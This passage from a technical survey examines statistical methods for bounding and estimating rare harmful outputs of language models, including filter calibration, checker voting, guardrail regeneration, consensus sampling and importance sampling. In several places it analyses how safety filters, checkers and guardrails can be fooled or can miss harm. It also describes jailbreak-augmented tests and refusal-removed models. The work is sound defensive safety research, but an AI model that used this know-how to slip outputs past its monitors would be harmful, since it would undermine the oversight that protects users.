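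The paper's introduction describes finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem for the method above guarantees only that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most δ as the number of prompts grows without bound. The theorem requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the machine score, but it does assume that the recorded ratings vary continuously, which isn't true if the system often declines and many prompts have a rating of exactly zero. That probably matters little when the tail contains plenty of different ratings. For very rare harms, the method has the same weakness as the t-test in HC-RLHF, because a sample that contains no disasters also omits the variance they would add.

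Chen and colleagues test two alternatives that are valid at any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which shifts every quantile by the same number of percentage points. The other uses Berk–Jones statistics, which give tighter bounds at the extremes. The DKW version can be very conservative. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the shift is about 1.75 points, so the bound sets the top 1.75% of the distribution to the maximum score of 1. That is 17.5% of the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR for the worst tenth can't go below 0.175, even if no answer is harmful.

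In the experiments, Llama 2 7B generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from a public toxicity dataset. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on skewed data supplied the machine scores. The experiments used 60% of the prompts to choose the threshold and the rest to test it, with limits of 0.15 to 0.35 on the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10%. All three methods kept the measured CVaR within the limit. The large-sample version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest draws per delivered answer. The number of draws fell as the machine scores agreed better with Detoxify's. This setup is a fair test of the statistics, but real disagreements between people and classifiers may differ from the ones simulated here.

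### Testing several settings

Choosing a temperature is harder than choosing a single threshold, because harm can rise and then fall as temperature increases, whereas it moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. A developer who tests many settings and keeps one that passes will sometimes keep one that exceeds the limit but passed by chance. If 20 settings all slightly exceed the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time.

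Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of multiple comparisons. For every setting, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit d. The developer calculates a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing such a good result if the null hypothesis were true. For costs between 0 and 1 with a sample mean of c̄, they use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, the smaller of

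exp(−n × KL(c̄, d)) and e × P(Bin(n, d) ≤ ⌈n × c̄⌉)

KL(c̄, d) is the divergence between the harm rates c̄ and d, with c̄ replaced by d if c̄ is larger. Bin(n, d) is the number of harmful answers in n draws when the true harm rate is d, and e is about 2.72. When no answer is harmful, the first expression equals the exact probability of that result, (1 − d)ⁿ.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error among the settings. With 20 settings and a total error of 5%, each setting needs a p-value of at most 0.25%. The pharmacy's 15 harmful answers in 3,000 draws have a p-value of about 0.5% against its 1% limit, which is low enough for testing five settings but not twenty. The correction requires only modestly more data. If no harmful answers appear, showing that a setting meets a 1% limit takes 299 draws when testing one setting and 597 draws per setting when testing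 twenty.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% error allowance among the settings. The developer orders the settings before looking at the data, perhaps from what seems safest to what seems riskiest, then tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. A false pass can occur only if the first bad setting in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if the order is poor, but testing may then stop before it reaches any useful setting. The developer can also start from several places in the order and divide the 5% among them, which suits a parameter like temperature whose best value isn't obvious.

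With any of these corrections, there is at least a 95% chance that all the settings that pass are within the limit. The developer can therefore choose the most helpful of them using the same data. If none passes, the developer has to collect more data, improve the model or accept a higher limit.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every user's message. The method can limit the mean, VaR, CVaR or measures of how unequally harm falls on different users. A single confidence bound on the whole distribution of losses covers many of these measures at once, so examining another quantile requires no further correction, although testing another system prompt does.

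In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XXL 20 candidate system prompts and measured the toxicity of its answers to 3,500 user messages. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness score violated this limit on separate test data, while the most helpful one that passed the procedure met it. The limit applies to VaR, so it doesn't restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% of answers can be. They also note that the guarantee doesn't apply to each individual user, and that the temperature must be the same in testing and deployment.

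### Regenerating until a filter accepts

Many systems respond to a rejected draft by generating another one. If a prompt has harm probability h, and the filter rejects a share s of harmful drafts and a share f of harmless ones, the harm probability of the first accepted draft is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

A filter that detects 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones lowers the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.05% for one prompt, but from 90% to only about 32% for another. It divides the odds of harm by 19 in both cases, but the second prompt's odds start at 9 to 1, so they are still almost 1 to 2 after filtering.

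Capping the number of drafts limits the damage. The table shows the results for the prompt with a 90% harm probability when the system declines after a set number of rejected drafts.

| Maximum drafts | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 24.7% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 52.8% | 22.1% |
| No limit | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0% |

For the prompt with a harm probability of 1%, allowing three drafts instead of one lowers the share of declined requests from 5.9% to 0.02% and raises the harm probability only from 0.050% to 0.053%.

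A filter's average detection rate therefore doesn't determine how much a system with regeneration reduces average harm. Suppose 1% of traffic consists of prompts with a harm probability of 90% and the rest never leads to harm. The average harm rate is 0.9% without a filter, 0.045% if the system declines after one rejected draft, and 0.32% if it regenerates without limit. Anyone calibrating a threshold should test the complete regeneration loop, because testing only single drafts would underestimate harm by a factor of seven in this example.

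### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

One way to strengthen the filter is to ask several checkers. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A language model proposes an answer, n randomly sampled checkers vote on it, and the system delivers it if at least k approve. Otherwise it generates a new answer. The average cost of an answer, in units of one unchecked draft, is

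(1 + n × c_r) / P(a draft passes)

where c_r is the cost of one check relative to one draft. Given the checkers' approval rates, a search over n and k finds the cheapest combination for any target failure rate.

This was tried on a maths problem where the user insists on a wrong answer, and on a customer service bot that has to keep a password secret. Without checkers, 62% of answers were bad in the first task and 22% in the second. Checkers approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones in the first task, and 95% of good answers and 18% of bad ones in the second.

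Their first estimate of the failure rate assumes that checkers are equally likely to approve any bad answer. It predicts that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take only about 40 to 50 times the resources needed without checkers. But checkers drawn from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so nearly all of them may approve a plausible bad answer. The second estimate accounts for this by giving each sampled answer its own approval rate, which raises the prediction to 109 times for the first task and 160 times for the second.

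With six checkers, 15.6% of delivered answers were bad in the first task and 3.2% in the second. The first estimate had predicted 15.5% and 2.2%, and the second 17.2% and 4.2%. Watts and Sokol state that an answer needed four approvals, but their formula for the first estimate gives 15.5% and 2.2% only if the requirement was three. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.35%. So the predictions look good only if three approvals were actually required.

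The experiments don't come close to testing the trillion-to-one claim. The proof that failures shrink exponentially with cost assumes that, of all possible answers, the one with the highest approval rate is safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a harmful answer that checkers approve 95% of the time, while they approve harmless answers only 90% of the time. Requiring 93 approvals from 100 checkers would raise the harm rate to about 4%, and requiring 930 from 1,000 would raise it above 90%. A sample of 50 drafts, the number used for the password task, would miss such an answer 61% of the time.

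### Regenerating one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* checks text as the model writes it, so that one bad sentence doesn't require discarding a long answer. When a full stop or line break becomes likely and the current passage is long enough, the system treats the passage as a complete claim. It then passes all the text so far to a guardrail, a classifier that gives probabilities for "safe" and for several categories of harm. If "safe" doesn't lead by a chosen margin, the system deletes the latest claim and tries again from the end of the previous one. If repeated attempts fail, it adds noise to the model's stored internal state or masks parts of it to produce more varied continuations. The stated constraint applies to each claim separately, but the guardrail may also detect harmful combinations of claims because it receives all the text so far.

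The first of the paper's three theorems gives an upper bound on risk, where an answer's risk is 1 minus the probability the guardrail assigns to it being safe. As worded, the theorem seems to say that a new answer's risk is below the bound with probability 1 − δ. However, the proof uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which bounds the mean risk. If 5% of answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the mean is 0.05, so 0.07 is a correct upper bound on the mean even though 5% of answers exceed it. The second theorem applies the procedure from *Learn then Test* to a set of configurations, again for the mean risk.

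Theorem 3 states that the method produces exactly the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers. It leaves out the step that disturbs the internal state and assumes that an unacceptable beginning always makes the whole answer unacceptable. Even with these simplifications, the theorem appears to be wrong, for the same reason that masking distorts grammar-constrained text. Suppose an answer has two claims, and the first is A or B with equal probability. Both are acceptable, and so is every continuation of A, but only 10% of the continuations of B are. The restricted distribution begins with A 91% of the time. The algorithm begins with A only half the time, because it never goes back beyond the latest claim.

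This can make the output more harmful. If half of the continuations of B that the guardrail accepts are harmful, regenerating whole answers leads to harm 4.5% of the time. Regenerating claim by claim leads to harm 25% of the time, because the system keeps a risky opening and regenerates what follows until the guardrail accepts it.

The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models, described in the paper as having 8 and 13 billion parameters, and two public sets of harmful requests with added text designed to defeat safety training. The claim-based method had the lowest measured risk and the lowest upper bound of the six methods compared. Every configuration certified for a mean risk of 0.10 stayed below that limit. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored computations, compared with over 40 for choosing the best of ten complete answers. The time saved is useful, but the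 low risk figures are less informative because the risk is the guardrail's own score and the method regenerates text until it passes the guardrail.

### A bound for any prompt

Calibration on sampled prompts gives no guarantee against a user who searches for a prompt that defeats the filter. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Its method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It adds a small guide model that is trained only on text from that domain and does not receive the user's prompt.

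The main model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to prompt x. The system delivers it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(bN) × G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer and b sets the tolerance per token. If R proposals in a row fail, the system declines. Any answer that can pass has a probability of at most 2^(bN) × G(y) in each round, so the system's total probability of giving that answer is at most

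R × 2^(bN) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so no prompt can raise the bound. Suppose b = 4, R = 1 and the answer has 50 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/64, as it might for text about tax fraud in a medical system, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If it gives each token a probability of 1/4, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, which imposes no restriction, as the operator wants for answers on the intended topic.

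The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds over every forbidden answer is impractical, so they certify the largest bound in a finite list of forbidden answers. They suggest that an operator who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one listed answer a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That bound meets the operator's target for a single answer, but if the list contained 10,000 answers and each reached the bound, the expected number could be about 3,000 a year. Rewordings that aren't on the list would add to that number.

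A tighter certificate also blocks more legitimate answers. In the medical experiment, which used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters, a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every answer on the forbidden list meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. On a standard medical test, the share of questions where the model was right and the system accepted the correct answer fell from 73.4% without the certificate to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more proposals per request would reduce these losses, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of proposals.

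VALID limits off-topic answers rather than harmful ones. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer, even if the user asked how often to shower. They also warn that a weak guide may not distinguish a statement from its opposite. The method would therefore do little to prevent the pharmacy's harmful "Yes", which is a short, ordinary answer within the domain.

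### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relies on a group of models, some of which are safe, without requiring the operator to know which ones. Suppose there are m models and the operator assumes that at least s are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer y from it. It then calculates the probability that every model gives to y and accepts the answer with probability

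(mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all m probabilities)

After R rounds without an acceptance, it declines. An answer that only one model is likely to give has little chance of acceptance.

The chance of drawing and accepting y in one round is exactly the mean of its s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the mean over the s safest models, whichever they are. Adding up over all harmful answers and all rounds gives

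P(harmful answer) ≤ R × (mean harm probability of the s safest models)

Unlike domain certification, this bound covers the total probability of harm and needs no list of forbidden answers. With three models, s = 2 and R = 10, two models with a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ would keep the system's harm probability at or below 10⁻⁵, even if an attacker fully controlled the third. The bound would be useless if the attacker controlled two models, or if the models shared a flaw, such as a dangerous error learned from similar training data.

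How often the system declines depends on how much the safe models' answers overlap. If the two safe models have identical distributions and the third never gives the same answers, half of the rounds end in acceptance and the system declines 0.1% of requests after ten rounds. If the safe models share only 1% of their probability because they usually word their answers differently, the acceptance rate per round falls to 0.5% and the system declines 95% of requests. Raising R to 1,000 would reduce this to 0.7%, but the bound on harm would rise to 10⁻³. Consensus sampling therefore seems better suited to short or standardized answers than to free text, where two models rarely produce the same words. The operator also needs every model's probability for each answer, which some commercial services don't provide.

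*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling for groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones. It tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excludes models from the decision if they appear unsafe for a particular task. The paper proves that this keeps risk below a controllable threshold. Correctly identifying unsafe models is very important in a small group, because wrongly excluding one safe model from a group of three safe and two unsafe ones would leave the safe models without a majority.

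## Estimating harms too rare to observe directly

Consensus sampling can turn a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ for individual models into a guarantee for the whole system, but someone first has to show that the models' harm probability is that low. Showing this by direct sampling at 95% confidence takes about three million draws with no harmful output, even for a single prompt. Several recent methods use far fewer draws, either by making harmful answers more common or by searching for them. So far they mostly produce estimates and lower bounds, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

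### Estimates and bounds for one prompt

For a fixed prompt x, decoding setting and judge, let h be the prompt's harm probability. An estimate is a best guess at h and may be too high or too low. A lower bound supports the claim that h is at least some value, and an upper bound that it is at most some value. After a million draws without harm, the direct estimate and the lower bound are both 0, but the 95% upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

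Estimating a small h precisely takes even more draws than bounding it. With n direct draws, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nh), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/h draws. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take roughly 100 billion draws.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model q, called the proposal, which is more likely to produce harm, and then corrects for the difference. With costs c(y) of 0 or 1, multiplying and dividing by q gives

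h = Σ_y π(y | x) × c(y) = Σ_y q(y | x) × [π(y | x) / q(y | x)] × c(y)

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from q, so we can estimate it from n such answers:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ_i [π(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x)] × c(y_i)

The ratio π/q is the answer's weight. If the proposal q makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as π does, that answer's weight is 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every harmful answer π can produce.

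In an example with invented figures, a customer asks the pharmacy assistant for the dose of a children's syrup. The assistant misplaces the decimal point with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ and gives the adult dose with probability 8 × 10⁻⁶, so h is 10⁻⁵. The table compares direct sampling with three proposals.

| Source of the draws | Decimal error | Adult dose | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 10 million |
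| Balanced proposal | 10% | 40% | 100 |
| Lopsided proposal | 50% | 0.01% | 640,000 |
| Blind proposal | 50% | 0% | Impossible |

The balanced proposal makes both errors 50,000 times as likely, so every harmful answer has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 50 of 100 draws are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 100 = 10⁻⁵.

The blind proposal never produces the adult dose, so its estimates converge to 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value. The lopsided proposal is unbiased, but its estimates are almost never close to the true value. An adult dose has a weight of 0.08, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a decimal error. With 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that no adult dose appears, in which case the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If one appears, the estimate is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times the true value.

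Yang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. The squared relative error of an estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the proposal's own harm probability and D measures how far the mix of harmful answers under the proposal differs from the mix under the original model (technically, a chi-square divergence). Both the balanced and the lopsided proposal have an r of about 0.5, which makes the first term about 1. D is zero for the balanced proposal and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. A proposal that produces harm half the time can therefore be excellent or nearly useless.

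A tester can't reliably tell which from the sample. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which falls when the weights are very unequal. But in nine out of ten runs with the lopsided proposal, all the harmful answers sampled are decimal errors with identical weights, so the effective sample size among harmful answers is as high as possible. As Yang and colleagues point out, observed weights can't show that a proposal covers harmful answers nobody has observed.

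An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so long answers are more likely to have extreme weights. If the original model gives each token of a harmful answer 1.05 times the probability that the proposal does, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000.

### Proposals built from the model itself

Angell and colleagues make their proposal distribution by adjusting the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. To bring it closer to the original, they can mix in a share α of the original model's next-token probabilities at each step, and they can let the original model finish the answer after a chosen number of tokens. Mixing keeps each token's ratio at or below 1/α. With α = 0.5, the maximum weight of a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, which is too high to be a useful limit. If the original model takes over after ten tokens, the maximum falls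 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching early probably reduces amplification only slightly, because the first few tokens tend to determine whether a model refuses.

The adjustment also has to be strong enough that harm is no longer rare, but not so strong that the proposal writes harmful answers the original model would hardly ever give. Angell and colleagues choose all the settings with the cross-entropy method. They draw answers from a random set of candidate proposals, weight the harmful ones by how likely they are under the original model, and pick the proposal that gives this weighted set the highest log-probability. They did this on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and used the chosen proposal for all of them. In their tests, it had a lower mean squared error than proposals with the other adjustment strengths they tried, but the method can't select for a kind of harm that no candidate produced.

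For the misuse test, they compared estimates from 1,000 proposal draws per request with direct estimates from the 10,000 draws described earlier, and the two mostly agreed. Overall, they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws for the same accuracy. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, including one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

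This is good evidence for harm probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, but not much below that. The comparison leaves out every request with no harmful answer in 10,000 direct draws, which is 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Direct estimates near the limit are also poor references, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any probability from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. For one request to Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹². That could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the main way Phi-4 gives a harmful answer, as in the pharmacy example, and nobody can draw enough answers to find out. For another model, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, which is even harder to interpret because a sampled zero gives little information about a probability of, say, 10⁻⁷.

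The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues also outline an extension to reasoning models, which they haven't tested. Each sample's weight would have to include the reasoning as well as the final answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Because that weight is a product over tokens, thousands of extra tokens could make it vary enormously.

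Yang and colleagues estimated rarer harms by training the proposal's weights directly. The training objective rewards a substitute signal that rises as harm gets closer, and penalizes distance from the original model. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically to the observed importance weights. The signal can be broader than the harm itself. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of issuing any delete command. But it must not be narrower than the harm, because training would then miss some routes to it.

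They checked results at 10⁻⁹ using events whose true probability they could calculate another way, such as a particular token appearing in the answer. At each step, the model assigns that token a probability, whether or not it is picked. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the answer ends gives an unbiased estimate, from a single answer, of the probability that the token appears. If the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, one answer gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears in it.

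Measured against these references, the trained proposals were on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, with training included in the comparison. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is good for so few draws, but a token appearing is a much simpler event than a harmful answer, which can take countless forms and has no obvious training signal that covers them all.

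### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by searching a tree of all possible answers, in which each token is a branch. Their algorithm extends paths one token at a time, giving priority to those that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful answers. When the judge labels a path harmful, the algorithm adds that path's probability to a running total and stops exploring beyond it. These paths don't overlap, so the total is a lower bound on h. A poor search makes the bound looser but still valid, at least if the assumptions below hold.

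The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on the request for dangerous chemical information when the search considered the ten most likely tokens at each step. The upper bounds are the sampling bounds reported earlier for the same experiment.

| Temperature | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.047 |
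| 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |

The lower bound rises steeply at first, as we would expect when harmful answers begin with unlikely tokens. It drops slightly between temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, but this doesn't show that the model became safer. A higher temperature spreads probability over more answers, so the search may have found a smaller share of the harm.

In two further experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, harm was common enough to observe by sampling, and the results show how loose the search's lower bound can be. At a temperature of 1, 8.6% of sampled answers to one request were harmful, while the search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁹. For another request, the figures were 10% and 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson lower bounds were 2.4% and 2.7%, so they are the better choice when sampling finds harm, and the search is useful only when sampling finds none.

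### Harmful beginnings and truncated vocabularies

The lower bound is certain only if a harmful beginning makes the whole answer harmful. Nazeri and colleagues build this condition into their definition of harm, by analogy with a robot that has already hit an obstacle. The condition holds in most of their experiments, where lists of forbidden words serve as the judge, because later tokens can't remove a word from the text. It often fails when harm depends on meaning. On the pharmacy's alcohol question, a judge that labels the opening "Yes" harmful would give a lower bound of 0.10, which is above the true harm probability of 0.08 because the assistant sometimes corrects itself.

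A word list also has the opposite problem, because it counts an answer that mentions a forbidden word in a warning. The simplest remedy is to add up the probabilities of only the complete answers that a competent judge has labelled harmful. The bound would be lower, since each complete answer is less probable than its beginning, but it would not depend on the assumption.

The bound also depends on how the algorithm treats the tokens it ignores. Its pseudocode takes next-token probabilities "given" the temperature and k, and explores only tokens with a probability above zero. That suggests top-k sampling with the usual rescaling, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If so, the bound applies to a policy with top-k truncation and may be too high for the same model without it. For example, with k = 10, if the ten most likely tokens have a total probability of 90% at each of 20 steps,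 rescaling multiplies the probability of the whole path by (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by multiplying the original probabilities without rescaling them. The result is a lower bound for the full distribution. It is also a lower bound for the truncated one, because rescaling can only raise the probability of a path that remains after truncation.

### What a lower bound can refute

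With these caveats, a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ rules out any smaller harm probability for this prompt. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their harmful examples that a model "cannot be certified for safety". That is right if safety means that no harmful output can occur, but too strong if it means that the harm probability is below a limit such as one in a million. A probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would satisfy both that limit and the lower bound.

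The lower bound doesn't support the one-in-a-million limit either, because the search may have missed nearly all the harm. Even a lower bound of zero is no evidence of safety. For Phi-4 on a related request, the search returned exactly zero at a temperature of 0.2 but a tiny positive number at 0.4. Temperature doesn't affect which ten tokens rank highest, so the harmful answers found at 0.4 must also have been possible at 0.2.

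### Markov chains and splitting

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a sequence of answers by repeatedly revising the last one. If s(y) is a score that is high for the rare behaviour, they aim to sample answers with probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(γ × s(y))

where a larger γ favours rarer answers. As in Karan and Du's whole-answer tempering, each step has the model rewrite the answer from a random point onward. For answers of fixed length, the chain accepts the new version with probability

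min(1, exp(γ × (s_new − s_old)))

and otherwise keeps the old one. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model itself wrote the new ending. The method therefore needs neither the model's weights nor a separate unsafe model, only a service that can continue a partial answer. To recover the original probabilities, Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of γ and combine them with a technique from computational chemistry called MBAR, which also estimates the unknown normalizing constants.

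The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with a 16-token story opening as the prompt. The two scores were the text's reading difficulty and its log-probability. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the chains estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. They also revealed an odd failure, in which many of the hardest texts to read repeated one syllable dozens of times and the model assigned them fairly high probability.

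Dorman and colleagues' error estimates are less reassuring in the far tail. They discarded the start of each chain, removed results that failed a convergence check and calculated 96% intervals by resampling whole chains. But doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by nearly their full size, and the researchers describe these estimates as probably correct only to the order of magnitude. If every chain misses the same kind of rare answer, resampling the chains can't reveal the omission.

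Reading difficulty varies smoothly, whereas a harm label is usually 0 or 1. With such a label, all harmless revisions have the same score, so a chain that starts from a harmless answer accepts every one of them and has no guidance. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute score for such cases, which raises the same question of coverage as the training signal used by Yang and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues applied the chain method to their own events, it found no instances of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The chain method competes with their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

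Splitting is another way to work with the original model alone. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many weighted answers in parallel. At fixed points, they pause and use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. They generate more continuations of the answers that seem likely to become harmful and fewer of the common harmless ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.01 is alone in its group and is replaced by ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful.

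The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, so a misleading signal increases the error without shifting the average. But splitting can only copy beginnings that have already been sampled. If harm requires an opening token with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a run with 1,000 parallel answers will miss it 99.9% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues' error theory applies as the number of parallel answers grows without limit, so it doesn't give a guaranteed interval for a run of 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from physics, adaptive multilevel splitting.

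### Extrapolating from a less safe version

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate a rare failure rate by extrapolation rather than reweighting. They take Qwen3 4B and a version of it with its refusal behaviour removed, and create intermediate models by averaging the two sets of logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the modified version. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate where that rate is below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1, which corresponds to the original model.

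Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7. It falls by a factor of ten for every 0.2 increase in α, so extending the line to the original model (α = 1) predicts a rate of 10⁻³·⁵, or about 0.03%. If the 1% is one compliant answer out of 100, a second would raise the prediction to about 0.18%, nearly six times as much. Their fits use more than two points, which helps, but they stop at the first α with no compliant answers. The last points are therefore included only if they have at least one compliant answer, which tends to push the estimate upward.

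The straight line is an empirical pattern, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge, and could fail in other settings. If it does, more draws can't correct the extrapolation, whereas importance sampling converges to the right answer with more draws if the proposal distribution covers all the harmful outputs.

Their test used HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to distinguish requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 draws from those with none. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws, but the test measured success by AUROC, which depends only on how the requests are ranked. The score would be the same if every estimated probability were 1,000 times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests to investigate, but not to estimate how often they cause harm.

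Pernice and Aranguri also report a clear advantage over importance sampling. But their importance sampling drew directly from the modified model, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal.

### Why a tight upper bound is still missing

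The upper end of a confidence interval around an importance-sampling estimate is not a reliable safety limit, because it can be well below the true harm probability. With the lopsided pharmacy proposal and 1,000 draws, the usual normal approximation would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ in a typical run. The true harm probability is 10⁻⁵, and the bound would fall below it in about 90% of runs. Intervals from Markov chains and splitting have the same weakness when a run misses part of the harm.

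A better proposal or search can't remove this problem by itself. If a model's possible answers to a prompt are divided into a million groups, each with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, a method that judges 100,000 answers examines at most 100,000 groups. At least one group therefore has no more than a 10% chance of being examined. If all the answers in that group and no others are harmful, the method will usually see only harmless answers and reach the same conclusion as for a perfectly safe model. To have a 95% chance of catching the harm whichever group it is in, a method has to judge at least 950,000 answers. Direct sampling needs three million, about three times that minimum.

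The minimum is lower if a few answers are very common. If stock refusals account for half of the probability, judging each of them once covers that half, and the minimum falls to about 475,000. For a prompt with very short answers, a tree search could find answers that cover nearly all the probability. Judging them would give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of harm, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the answers judged harmless. This is rarely possible for long answers, because the probability is spread over too many of them.

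To do much better, a method has to assume something about where harm can occur. Yang and colleagues could calculate precise probabilities for the appearance of a token because they knew exactly which outputs counted and could read the token's probability at every step. This approach doesn't work for answers that are harmful because of what they mean. A tester could instead assume that the proposal makes every harmful answer at least 1,000 times as likely as the original model does. Then 3,000 draws from the proposal with no harmful answers would give a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the original model's probability of harm. A tester with access to both models can check the ratio for any particular answer, but not for the harmful answers that nobody has found.

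## From tested prompts to deployment

Knowing the exact harm probability of 1,000 test prompts is not enough to forecast harm after release. A deployed model will receive millions of other prompts, some of them many times, and the test may have missed the few prompts that cause most of the harm. To make a forecast, a tester has to assume something about how harm probabilities vary from prompt to prompt.

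### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most harmful test prompts to forecast how harmful the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They call a prompt's harm probability its elicitation probability. The closest earlier work they know of is Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which estimated how often a model would produce one specific token on randomly drawn prompts. Wu and Hilton had the model always choose its most likely token, so each prompt either produces the specific token or doesn't, and every harm probability is 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues sample the answers as well as the prompts, so a tester can see a prompt's risk before it has produced any harmful answer.

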